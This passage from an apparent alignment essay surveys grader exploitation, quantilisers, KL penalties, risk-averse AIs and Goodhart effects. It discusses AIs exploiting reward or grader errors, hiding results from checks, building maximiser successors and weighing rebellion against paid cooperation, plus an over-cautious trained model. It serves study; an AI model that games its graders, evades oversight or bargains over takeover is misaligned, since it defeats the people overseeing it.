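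Turner explains why an agent would avoid deceiving itself, but that does not guarantee that its values match what its designers wanted. An agent that wants a million dollars could alter its memory so that it believed it had the money. Both sides expected it to reject this plan, because it judges the plan by its present values and can see that it would be no richer. But if it values counterfeit money as much as real money, printing counterfeit notes is a good plan by its present values, and thinking harder about those values will not reveal a problem.

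The defender hoped that further training would close this gap. An AI that starts out finding mostly real diamonds gets more reinforcement for finding them, and so becomes better at telling them from fakes. This works only while somebody or something outside the AI can still tell the two apart.

A small calculation shows what each side needs. Suppose every liemond plan outscores every diamond plan, and the planner picks the best of n independent ideas. If a share q of its ideas are liemond plans, the chance that it picks one is:

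1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Ideas compared | 1 idea in 10,000 is a liemond plan | 1 idea in 100 million is a liemond plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.000005% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 1 million | almost 100% | 1% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

The defender expects training on real diamonds to keep q tiny. The sceptic expects n to be large and q to rise as the planner learns what scores well.

The defender's favourite comparison was with image generators. A search for the image that a face detector rates highest may find one that exploits the detector and looks nothing like a face. But suppose someone samples 10,000 images from a generator trained on photographs of faces and keeps the five with the highest ratings. The defender was willing to bet that all five would show faces. The sceptic agreed, but thought that 10,000 samples, or about 13 bits, was not much optimisation. The method is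 safe as long as finding an image that fools the detector takes more bits than the search applies, which limits how much useful optimisation it can provide.

### Whether planning means maximising a value function

The disagreement turns on whether a capable agent's planning amounts to maximising its value function. The answer depends on how the agent works.

An agent might have one network that predicts the results of its actions and a value network that rates those results. It uses tree search to explore branching sequences of actions, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The defender accepted that this agent is optimising for the output of its value network. If that network overrates liemonds and the search reaches a plan for making them, the agent will make them. The agent is safe only if the part that proposes actions never leads the search to such a plan.

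The sceptic also described an agent that samples a whole future h, including its own action, with probability:

P(h) = exp(U(h)/T) ÷ the sum of exp(U(h′)/T) over all possible futures h′

Here U(h) is the utility the agent assigns to that future, and T is a small number that controls how strongly it favours the best ones. With T set to 1, a future with utility 30 is e²⁰ times as likely as one with utility 10, or nearly 500 million times. A few overrated futures can therefore make all the accurately rated ones very unlikely.

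Both sides agreed that this agent would need a U without exploitable errors. The defender did not expect anyone to build a competent agent of this kind, because considering every future takes far too much computation. The sceptic replied that efficient methods exist for some world models and that a neural network could approximate the calculation for others. An approximation would miss some futures, but the sceptic saw no reason to expect it to miss the harmful ones.

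The defender had in mind an agent that also chooses how to plan. It is a single large network whose actions include mental ones, such as deciding what to think about next or calling a planning routine. The routine works on whatever goal the agent gives it, such as finding food or getting a promotion, and the agent can reject an answer that seems too strange or extreme. The agent never gives the routine the goal of maximising the output of the agent's value function, so the routine does not look for errors in that function.

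This agent could do much better in the liemond case if it has good habits of thought. But something still chooses which goals to give the routine, and the sceptic thought this part could go wrong. In actor-critic training, one network learns to act and another, the critic, learns to estimate how well things are going. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, the acting network may learn to favour blue. Later it may find a bucket of blue paint and start painting diamonds, without ever having examined or reasoned about the critic.

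The defender replied that training can only reinforce habits that are rewarded during training. If painting diamonds never came up there, the acting network would have no particular tendency to do it. The sceptic answered that even correcting mistakes might not remove a habit of looking for tricks. Suppose the acting network finds an error in the critic every 100 training steps, and human feedback takes 50 steps to fix each one. Until the fix, training rewards the habit. The fix then changes the critic but does not penalise the habit. The defender expected the habit to fade anyway, because useful habits would keep earning rewards and eventually outweigh it, but only experiments could show who is right.

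A commenter on Turner's second post pointed out that every agent in one sense does what its evaluations favour, nearly by definition, but that it need not think about its evaluations and how to raise them, the way a hedonist thinks about pleasure. Turner found nothing to disagree with in this. However, liemonds can tempt any agent that does what its evaluations favour, even one that never thinks about those evaluations.

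### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that score-maximising agents have a serious problem, but he thought Turner had not compared it fairly with the problems of the alternative. A useful AI has to select very strongly among possible plans, and this can magnify an error in the values people instil in it just as it can an error in a grader.

Shah imagined a boy whose values are almost what his mother wanted. He values doing challenging things that require hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, someone training an AI to make diamonds might mistakenly reward it for making pictures of diamonds. Or they might reward the thought that a plan "will make pretty, transparent rocks", and the AI might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

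Turner answered that an agent's values don't have to be perfect, because they direct the search and are not its target. An AI that lost one of its diamond-related habits would still make diamonds. Shah accepted this but worried about values that pointed at the wrong thing, since an AI that valued pictures of diamonds would direct its search just as forcefully.

Shah also questioned whether a score-maximiser works against itself. Turner had described a man called Bill, who wants only to believe that he has diamonds and studies psychology to get better at deluding himself. Shah considered this a coherent goal. A conflict arises only if somebody else wants Bill to get real diamonds, and the same conflict exists between people and an AI whose values are slightly wrong.

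Even an AI that wants diamonds has to guard against errors in its idea of a diamond. In another of Shah's examples, the AI runs so many factories that a 0.001 per cent saving is valuable. It finds a cheaper process that leaves more impurities, so it has to work out how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. Turner replied that this AI would be trying to avoid a mistake, whereas a score-maximiser would be trying to find one.

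Another commenter on Turner's side argued that a score-maximiser requires both an actor that wants high scores and a grader that the actor can't fool, while an agent with its own values needs only the right values. Shah replied that instilling the right values and building a reliable grader are not separate jobs, because trainers who misjudge an AI's plans will probably reward the wrong thoughts and instil the wrong values. If they can judge its plans accurately, they already have a reliable grader.

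Shah called this argument loose and pointed out a gap in it. Judging plans 80 per cent as well as possible might be enough to instil good values, while a grader facing a determined actor might need more than 99 per cent. If so, Turner's design has a large practical advantage even though both designs depend on the same skill.

By the end, the commenter agreed that it was not obvious which design was better, but still preferred an agent with its own values. Shah said that if forced to choose, he would use a score-maximiser for tasks where people do not yet know what they want.

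### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought Turner's real objection was to simple, fixed graders that have to judge an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns. It would work about as well after losing a few, like the person who loses one habit involving sweets.

Byrnes also thought Turner's alternative still contained the conflict. An AI with a grader pursues what the grader counts as diamonds, and an AI with its own values pursues what the AI itself counts as diamonds. Either may not be what the programmer meant by diamonds. Something the programmer would call an exploit may look to the AI like a clever new way of making diamonds. Byrnes said the conflict seems to vanish only because Turner's account leaves out the programmer.

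Turner had answered a similar objection elsewhere. If he likes lattes and his child likes mochas, he argued, the child is not searching for ways to exploit the difference. He accepted that an AI that wanted paperclips would be dangerous to people who wanted love, but he thought the danger came from its reasons to take power from them, which he regarded as a separate problem from the optimiser's curse. This distinction is fair, but it does not solve the problem of liemonds, because the AI would only have to notice that they take fewer resources to make, without searching for differences between its values and its designers'.

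### How the views changed

After talking to Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. On 26 December 2022 he added a note to the first post saying that he was criticising only agents whose main or only aim is a high score from the grader, not every agent that uses one.

This made it important to say which agents count as score-maximisers. Turner had sketched a program that starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five possible changes at a time, and accepts the first one it predicts will lead to more diamonds. Shah asked why this was not a score-maximiser, since the changes seemed to serve only to raise the program's own evaluation. Turner later thought they had agreed that it was not one, and that their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much work each design would take.

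In 2022 Turner called his points "deeply important". When he later reread the second post, he was still excited by it, but described it as a medium-sized insight into how some agents think. He thought it sometimes applied to people, and perhaps would eventually apply to language models trained or prompted to act as agents.

Turner's own proposal was to take a model that had already learned about the world and reward it for collecting diamonds. In another exchange, a commenter pointed out that the rewards would have to be accurate in new but quite ordinary situations. For example, the AI might hide a diamond from whatever was checking for it, or the trainers might accidentally show it cubic zirconia.

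Turner was not convinced that better rewards were the natural solution. Even if they were, he said, people would have to get the rewards right only in situations the AI actually experienced, and only until it was smart enough to steer its own training. They would not have to grade every imaginable plan correctly, including plans designed to brainwash the grader. This is much easier than building a flawless grader, and close to what Carlsmith later asked for. But the AI may still become clever enough to find mistakes in its rewards before it is committed to diamonds, and whatever it learns in that period could become part of the values it later protects.

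## The case for limiting how hard a system optimises

Turner wanted to give an agent values that would steer it away from dangerous searches. An older proposal is to limit how hard the agent searches, on the assumption that its goal will contain errors. In Garrabrant's example, a slightly wrong target hardly mattered with ten draws but determined the result with 10,000. If no objective that people can write down is safe under unlimited optimisation, perhaps the design should reliably stop searching while errors in the goal still have little effect.

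### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

Arbital's *Mild optimization* illustrates the aim with an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, rather than covering the galaxy in pink cars or working to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score. Mildness is different from having little effect on the world, because an AI told to keep its side effects low might still try as hard as possible to get them to zero, and so exploit any flaw in how its designers measured them.

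An optimiser with a modest goal can still act in extreme ways. An AI that scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise would keep trying to become more certain of success. Satisficing, the obvious fix, allows mild plans but does not favour them. A satisficer accepts any plan that clears a threshold, such as a 95 per cent chance of a pink car. Buying a tin of paint might clear it, but so would using every resource on Earth to make certain of the car.

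A satisficer might also build a maximiser and leave the job to it, because a maximiser would almost certainly get the car painted. Building one need not take much effort. Arbital points out that even a lazy person who was clever enough would at some point find it easier to build an AI than to do the work.

### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing among the good-enough plans. Her agent, a quantiliser, starts from a base distribution γ, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions whose probabilities add up to q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to γ. If q is 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser over the actions to which γ gives a nonzero probability.

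MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make money on the stock market, with no concern for whether it crashes the market. A maximiser would crash the market if that made the most money. Human traders rarely crash the market, so a quantiliser based on them would rarely do so either, even with the same goal.

Taylor proved a limit on how much worse than γ such an agent can be. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, which can be zero but not negative, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser picks a. The quantiliser discards the actions below the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. This multiplies each of them by 1/q. (An action that straddles the cut-off gets less.) So for every action:

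Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm from the quantiliser ≤ (expected harm from the base distribution)/q

The proof uses no facts about the utility function or about which actions are harmful, so it holds even if the utility function ranks the worst actions highest. The designers need to know only that the base distribution is safe on average. No other rule that respects the cap on each action's probability achieves a higher expected utility, because the best strategy under the cap is to give each action the maximum allowed probability, starting with the highest-ranked, until the total reaches one.

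Suppose one in a million base actions is catastrophic. With q at 0.01, the risk per choice is at most 100 times that, or one in 10,000. The table gives this bound for other values of q, along with the log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation needed to land in the top fraction q.

| q | Optimisation, in bits | Highest possible risk per choice | Choices before the total could reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
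| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | no limit | none |

The simplest way to approximate a quantiliser is to draw many actions from the base distribution and pick at random from the best few. For q = 0.01, one could draw 1,000 actions and pick from the top ten. Ordinary best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee. An action can't be chosen unless it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on expected harm as a 0.01-quantiliser, and developers who use it are already close to Taylor's design.

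### Whether the limit survives many steps

An AI that works all day makes many choices. In the example above, a risk of one in 10,000 per choice adds up to 100 per cent over 10,000 choices, so the bound guarantees nothing. If the choices are independent, the bound is still 63 per cent. Sampling directly from the base distribution would cause a catastrophe in about 1 per cent of such runs.

That calculation assumes that a single action causes each catastrophe. The risk can grow more when a combination of actions causes the harm, because the limits on each action multiply. With q at 0.01, each action can become up to 100 times as likely as before, so a particular pair can become up to 10,000 times as likely and a particular set of three up to a million times.

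Taylor imagined a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, with a base distribution that makes buying and selling equally likely. Another computer happens to record 0 for every purchase and 1 for every sale, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The AI could use its trades to write the code of a hostile AI without ever making a trade more than twice as likely as it is under the base distribution. A quantiliser that judged each trade separately would have no reason to do this, but the limit on each trade would not prevent it.

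One reply is to quantilise whole plans. The factor of 1/q then applies once to the entire sequence, which deals with the trading example. It doesn't solve the earlier example, where a base plan of 10,000 actions already carries a risk of about 1 per cent, because multiplying that by 100 gives a bound of about 100 per cent, which is no limit. An agent also can't fix a long plan in advance if it has to react to events. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, suggested building the plan one step at a time, taking account of the steps already chosen, so that the result matches a draw from the whole-plan distribution. A commenter doubted that this would often work, because few sets of plans divide neatly into steps.

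So a quantiliser suits a few large decisions better than continuous work, and a longer job needs either a safer base distribution or a larger q.

### Where a safe base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the rotten apple, but it does need a heap that is nearly all sound. The paper leaves open where such a heap would come from.

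The usual answer is human behaviour, or a model that imitates it. People rarely cause catastrophes, but the guarantee is useful only if we can put a number on how rarely. To be 95 per cent confident that an imitator's rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a catastrophe, each realistic enough that a catastrophe could occur.

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) splits what the designers want into a part they wrote down and a hidden part they left out. He assumes they have demonstrations whose average hidden loss is at most k, since a good teacher may forget to mention a mistake but should not keep making it. Human behaviour has both good and bad side effects, but if the hidden part can only make things worse, a quantiliser that samples from the top fraction q of demonstrated actions has an average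 true performance of at least its written score minus k/q. No other method with the same limit on each action's probability can guarantee more.

The guarantee fails if the hidden part can also bring unlimited benefits, because benefits can cancel harms in the average. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of unnoticed good and the other half do 100 units of unnoticed harm. The base distribution then has an average hidden loss of zero, but a quantiliser whose written goal favours the harmful half loses 100 units every time. Taylor had recognised this weakness. Carey proves that only pure imitation is guaranteed to be safe when both benefits and harms are unlimited.

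Carey tested the method on three simple simulated tasks, using human demonstrations. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to move forwards but earned reward for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilisers imitated only the demonstrations with the highest rewards.

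Reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks, and the quantilisers did better than it in each. They clearly improved on plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, and only with q at 0.01. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than imitation, including at pinball, the one task where the theory gave a guarantee. A quantiliser that can't beat its own base distribution adds risk without any benefit. These experiments were small, though, and the quantilisers only approximated the ideal ones.

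### Choosing the limit

Taylor's proof applies to any q but gives a designer no way to choose one. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies similar agents, also takes the threshold as given and leaves open how an agent might adjust it with experience. Turner and Baker had already raised the problem of choosing q as an objection to quantilisers.

Gillen's answer, which he calls soft optimisation, is to set the limit by how reliable the proxy is. Developers can estimate a proxy's average error on ordinary plans by checking it against examples they kept out of training. By Taylor's argument, the average error on the plans that a quantiliser picks is at most 1/q times as large. So if the error on ordinary plans is e and the designers can tolerate an error of t, they need:

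q ≥ e/t

For example, if the proxy is wrong by 0.1 points on average and an error of 5 points is tolerable, q can go down to 0.02. A proxy ten times as accurate would allow a q of 0.002. The agent can therefore optimise harder as people get better at measuring what they want. Gillen's full version represents the goal as a probability distribution over utility functions. In some of his toy examples, the best policy differed slightly from a quantiliser because it also avoided the very highest-rated plans, whose estimates were too noisy.

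This is a better way to choose q than guessing, but the average error on familiar plans is weak evidence about a kind of plan that never appears among the examples. Gillen also concedes that the method would severely restrict an agent until people have much better proxies, which would tempt developers to bypass it, and that a trained network might pretend to optimise less strongly than it does.

### KL penalties

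Language-model developers already use a looser form of restraint. As *Explained simply quantilizers* points out, training from human feedback now usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The training then maximises:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. An unusual answer can still become the most likely, but only if its reward is high enough to make up for its low original probability. If β is 1, an answer that was originally a million times less likely than another needs about 13.8 more points of reward to become equally likely.

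A quantiliser limits how much more likely any single answer can become, whereas KL divergence is an average across answers, and the difference matters greatly for rare disasters. A 0.01-quantiliser moves 4.6 nats from its base distribution and can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million action to at most one in 10,000. A policy limited only to the same 4.6 nats of divergence could raise it to about 38 per cent. It would do so if the reward for the action were high enough, so a KL penalty protects least when the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors.

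One reader of Gillen's proposal argued that nearly every restraint, including the KL penalty, is the best defence against some imagined adversary. On this view, designers should ask which adversary most resembles the errors their proxy makes. Quantilisers are designed for the worst case in everything except the base distribution's average. This is a strong assumption, but for a system that might find catastrophic plans, it is probably closer to what people need than a limit on average movement.

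### Whether a limited system would stay limited

A quantiliser has less reason than a satisficer to build a maximiser. MIRI argues that building one is an excellent way to clear a threshold but is usually unlikely under the base distribution. If one base action in a million builds a maximiser, a 0.01-quantiliser will do so in at most one choice in 10,000.

But this depends on what people ordinarily do. Software engineers write programs that maximise something every day, so a base distribution drawn from their work would include many actions that delegate to optimisers. Gillen agrees that a quantiliser might create a maximiser as its successor, and suggests penalising plans that gain much more power than expected. A commenter replied that quantilising agents can be stable in this respect, citing work that was still unpublished.

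Another critic thought the whole approach missed the problem, which is conflict between goals. An AI with a goal of making only a few trillion paperclips might still choose to eliminate people as the surest way to achieve it. This is a good objection to satisficing but a weaker one to quantilisers, which are likely to choose such a plan only if such plans are reasonably common in the base distribution. Even so, if one base plan in 100 is harmful and the harmful plans all score highest, a 0.01-quantiliser does harm every time without breaking its guarantee.

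*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* goes further than either approach by trying to do without a utility function. It argues that researchers should not assume there is an objective function that could make a powerful AI behave morally.

### Whether it can compete

If useful plans are much rarer than one in 100 among human actions, a 0.01-quantiliser will seldom find one. Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantiliser would be roughly as capable as the best of 1,000 people, though he warns against relying too much on the comparison. An AI like that could be valuable if it worked quickly and cheaply, but working quickly means making many choices, and the guarantee weakens as the choices add up.

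One critic rejected quantilisers because they are practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser that must specify its strategy in fewer than log₂(1/q) bits, and MIRI was already dissatisfied with proposals to make an AI safe by restricting its communication. When q is 0.01, the limit is a severe 6.6 bits, barely more than one letter of the alphabet. The protection weakens quickly if developers make q tiny to get more useful work.

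Very small values of q are also hard to implement by sampling. Finding an action in the top 1 per cent takes about a hundred samples, but finding one in the top billionth takes about a billion. Developers would want to search instead, and a network trained to search may not stay within the limit. A commenter on Taylor's work suggested training two systems against each other, one to choose actions and the other to bet on whether an action came from the AI or from the base distribution. That could keep the AI close to its base distribution without billions of samples, but its safety would depend on how well the second system could tell the difference.

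The case for limiting optimisation, like Shah's argument for limited robustness, depends on whether a limited system can do useful work. Gillen hopes it can, and wants to use such a system to run experiments and solve mathematical problems for alignment research. A company competing to sell the most capable agent would have much less reason to accept the limit.

### A quantiliser under the omnipotence test

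A quantiliser does well on the half of the test that concerns knowledge. Knowing everything would improve its ranking of actions, but the guarantee holds for any ranking, so an omniscient 0.01-quantiliser is still at most 100 times as likely as its base distribution to do something catastrophic. A maximiser has no such protection, because better knowledge helps it find the actions that score highest because of errors in its goal.

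Unlimited power is a harder case. The quantiliser never picks new options that have no probability under the base distribution, just as Yudkowsky's limited planner ignores actions that nobody has approved. But Arbital describes an AI that can "directly ordain any possible outcome", and nobody has a record of what people do with that ability. Ordinary actions could also become dangerous. Saying "I wish this meeting would end" is harmless for a person, but perhaps not for an agent whose words come true. The designers measured the base distribution's safety at ordinary levels of power, so that measurement would no longer apply.

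On a strict reading, a quantiliser fails the omnipotence test because it may rank a catastrophe above everything else, and only the random choice makes that outcome unlikely. Arbital supports mild optimisation because it puts less strain on the rest of the design, but says designers should not deliberately rely on it as a fallback for known flaws.

### Risk-averse AIs

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill recommend training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the last. This limits how much an AI gains from extreme success without limiting how hard it searches. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could pay it to cooperate, and it would prefer a fairly reliable wage to a gamble on taking over the world.

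Their running example gives wealth of w dollars the utility:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The AI's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it gets. If a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success and failure leaves the AI with nothing, the expected utility of rebelling is about 0.5. If the AI thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars, it cooperates when 0.51 × u(x) is greater than 0.5. This requires x to be greater than 100 × ln 51, or about $393, which is around 10 cents a day when spread out as a wage. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would have to be promised most of the universe before it cooperated.

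More generally, some payment is enough to restrain the AI if and only if it thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win, so the design fails the omnipotence test. Thornley and MacAskill accept that it would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of success. They want to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal any bad goals they have and help to align their successors. A reader worried that such deals would prevent the failed early rebellions that might serve as a warning, leaving only the rebellions that nobody can stop. The reply on Forethought's newsletter was that an AI paid to reveal its misalignment would provide similar evidence without the damage.

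Another critic pointed out that an AI running a company with trillions of dollars has to take risks with resources to do its job. Thornley and MacAskill answer that hedge funds already have this problem with cautious traders, and solve it with bonuses that reward taking sensible risks with the fund's money. Designers can also make an AI too risk-averse. An extremely cautious one would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394.

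The newsletter reply describes quantilisers as similar in spirit, but describes training one as an open problem. Researchers have at least begun to train language models to be risk-averse. Zhang and colleagues used worked examples involving small sums, and the risk aversion carried over partly to enormous ones. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead wrote a short description of a risk-averse character. They gave it to a copy of each model as an instruction, then trained the original to answer as that copy would. The training used 960 open-ended situations and left out the multiple-choice gambles that made up the main test.

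The results on four open models were mixed. The researchers tested the models on questions in a different form, for instance with words such as "likely" in place of numerical odds. The best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for versions trained on worked examples. On two Gemma models, training on worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing every favourable gamble in a test of whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion. All four models developed an unintended stronger preference for immediate rewards.

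These models answered questions about imaginary money, and none had a real chance to gain power. The over-caution also matters for the proposal, because an AI that is too cautious may prefer a small, safe theft to its wages.

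## How proxies fail as optimisation grows

An imperfect proxy can still be worth optimising hard, although quantilisers and other mild optimisers give up some capability on the assumption that such a proxy gets less reliable as the search gets stronger. Suppose each option's score is its true value plus the grader's error, and that both are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Somebody draws 1,000 options and keeps the one with the highest score.

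The score is the sum of value and error, so its standard deviation is √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is about 3.24 on average, so the winner scores about 3.24 × √2, or 4.6. Value and error follow the same distribution, so each contributes half on average, and the winner's true value is about 2.3. A perfect grader would have found an option worth 3.2, so the error loses nearly a third of the possible gain. The winner is still far better than an average option, though, and drawing a million options raises the winner's true value to about 3.4.

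Gao and colleagues give the general rule for independent normal values and errors:

real share of the score = variance of value ÷ (variance of value + variance of error)

If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the real share of the score is one-fifth. The best of 1,000 options then scores about 7.2 but has a true value of only 1.4. With errors of this kind, selecting harder still helps, however much optimisation has already been applied.

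### Heavy and light tails

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa showed in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that this conclusion depends on the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Formally, e^(sx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive s. Financial returns are a familiar example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

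Thomas and Kwa imagined keeping only the options whose proxy score is above a threshold, then raising the threshold. If the tail of the proxy's error shrinks faster than any exponential and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the remaining options keeps rising. But if the error is heavy-tailed and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random, which they called catastrophic Goodhart.

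Fewer than 1 per cent of the draws from a standard normal distribution that exceed 4 also exceed 5. If the true value and the error are both normal, a very high total therefore most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly high error. If the error has a heavy tail, the larger it already is, the more likely it is to be at least a point larger. A very high total then most likely comes from one enormous error, and the true value can be anything.

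The table gives the average true value of the selected options. True value is standard normal throughout, and the heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve with fatter tails.

| Options kept | True value, normal error | True value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Best half | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Best 10% | 1.24 | 0.92 |
| Best 1% | 1.88 | 0.64 |
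| Best 0.1% | 2.38 | 0.29 |
| Best one in a million | 3.50 | 0.03 |

These figures come from a formula that applies when true value is standard normal. Integrating by parts shows that the average true value above a score threshold t equals the probability density of the score at t divided by the probability of scoring above t. For this heavy-tailed error, the ratio is roughly 3/t at high thresholds, so it falls towards zero as t rises. With normal errors it is roughly t/2, which keeps growing. If the tail of the error decays exactly exponentially, the ratio approaches a constant.

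Both results describe a limit that a real system may never approach. Suppose a grader is exact, except that a glitch adds 10 points to one option in 1,000. This error is bounded, so it has no heavy tail. The highest-graded of 100 options has an average true value of about 2.3, because usually none of the 100 has the glitch. The average falls to 1.4 with 1,000 options and is 1.5 with 10,000, because the winner is now usually one of a few glitched options. With a million options, about 1,000 have the glitch, and the average rises to 3.2. A designer who relied on the error being light-tailed would therefore be wrong about much of the range that matters, despite being right about the limit.

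Thomas and Kwa applied their result to the hope that AI could do alignment research, which they modelled as drawing random documents and keeping those that people rate most highly. If the raters' errors are heavy-tailed and the documents' quality is not, the top-rated documents may be no better than random ones. They conceded that quality and error are probably not independent in practice, since complicated plans tend to vary more in quality and be harder to judge.

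The word "catastrophic" can also mislead, because as long as value and error are independent, selecting for a high score is never worse on average than picking at random. A random research proposal is useless but probably harmless. Optimisation does harm only when high scores tend to go with low value.

### Heavy tails and KL penalties

A KL penalty offers little protection against a rare, enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of this. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, then for any reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average while staying within the limit. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very occasionally gives an answer with an extremely high score.

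For example, suppose the original model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x². A new policy could raise the chance of scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. This adds at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the original of about 0.08 nats. Raising the chance of scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 points, but the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original can hardly be better than the original, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

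The proof shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and his co-authors thought it more likely that both the reward and the divergence would grow in ordinary training. They also proved that if value has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of value, then relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also used an automated attack to search for strings that Starling scored too highly. Producing the best of these strings 1 per cent of the time would take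 more than 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points, so the attack found nothing like the theorem's enormous rewards for very few nats.

Light-tailed rewards suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the attack covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. If the errors are light-tailed, the theorems give no reason to expect true value to fall, yet experiments show that it does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value.

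### Errors that depend on what the search finds

Their own example shows how little dependence it takes. True value is again standard normal. The grader is exactly right about options worth less than −1 or more than 1, and makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 about those in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. But options worth 10 are so rare that nearly every score of 10 belongs to a middling option with a large error. However strong the selection becomes, the winner's true value settles at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but strong selection favours the top of the middling range.)

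A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post made a similar objection. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is usually informative, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer did not expect the resulting error to behave like random noise.

Omitting something people care about from an AI's goal also makes errors depend on the search. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world with several attributes that all matter to people and compete for limited resources. The AI's goal includes only some of them. The AI can raise its score whenever resources taken from an omitted attribute would improve one in its goal. So if its search ends at a fixed state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

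Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four attributes. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers leave diversity and well-being out of the goal because both are hard to measure. The table shows one path through this model, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each.

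| Revenue + engagement (the proxy) | Diversity + well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

At first the AI makes things better, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint it does more harm than good, and the last 1 per cent of improvement in the proxy lowers true utility by nearly two points.

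The loss here stops at 14.1 because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. The main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It gives the exact condition under which pursuing any incomplete goal eventually leads to utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for each level of utility, the achievable states at or above that level form a bounded set. In effect, sufficiently extreme trades between attributes must lower utility. If people could always exchange one unit of diversity for one unit of revenue and valued them equally, the condition would fail and the exchange would do no harm.

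The theorem supports the suspicion that a small omission can be disastrous in the limit, but its assumptions are strong. It assumes that the things people value compete for resources, yet some of them don't compete with anything an AI would be trying to increase. It also assumes that the AI optimises as far as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by revising the goal at intervals as the state of the world changes. To do this, people must notice what is getting worse while they can still change the goal.

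### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this. A proxy is initially acceptable if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy.

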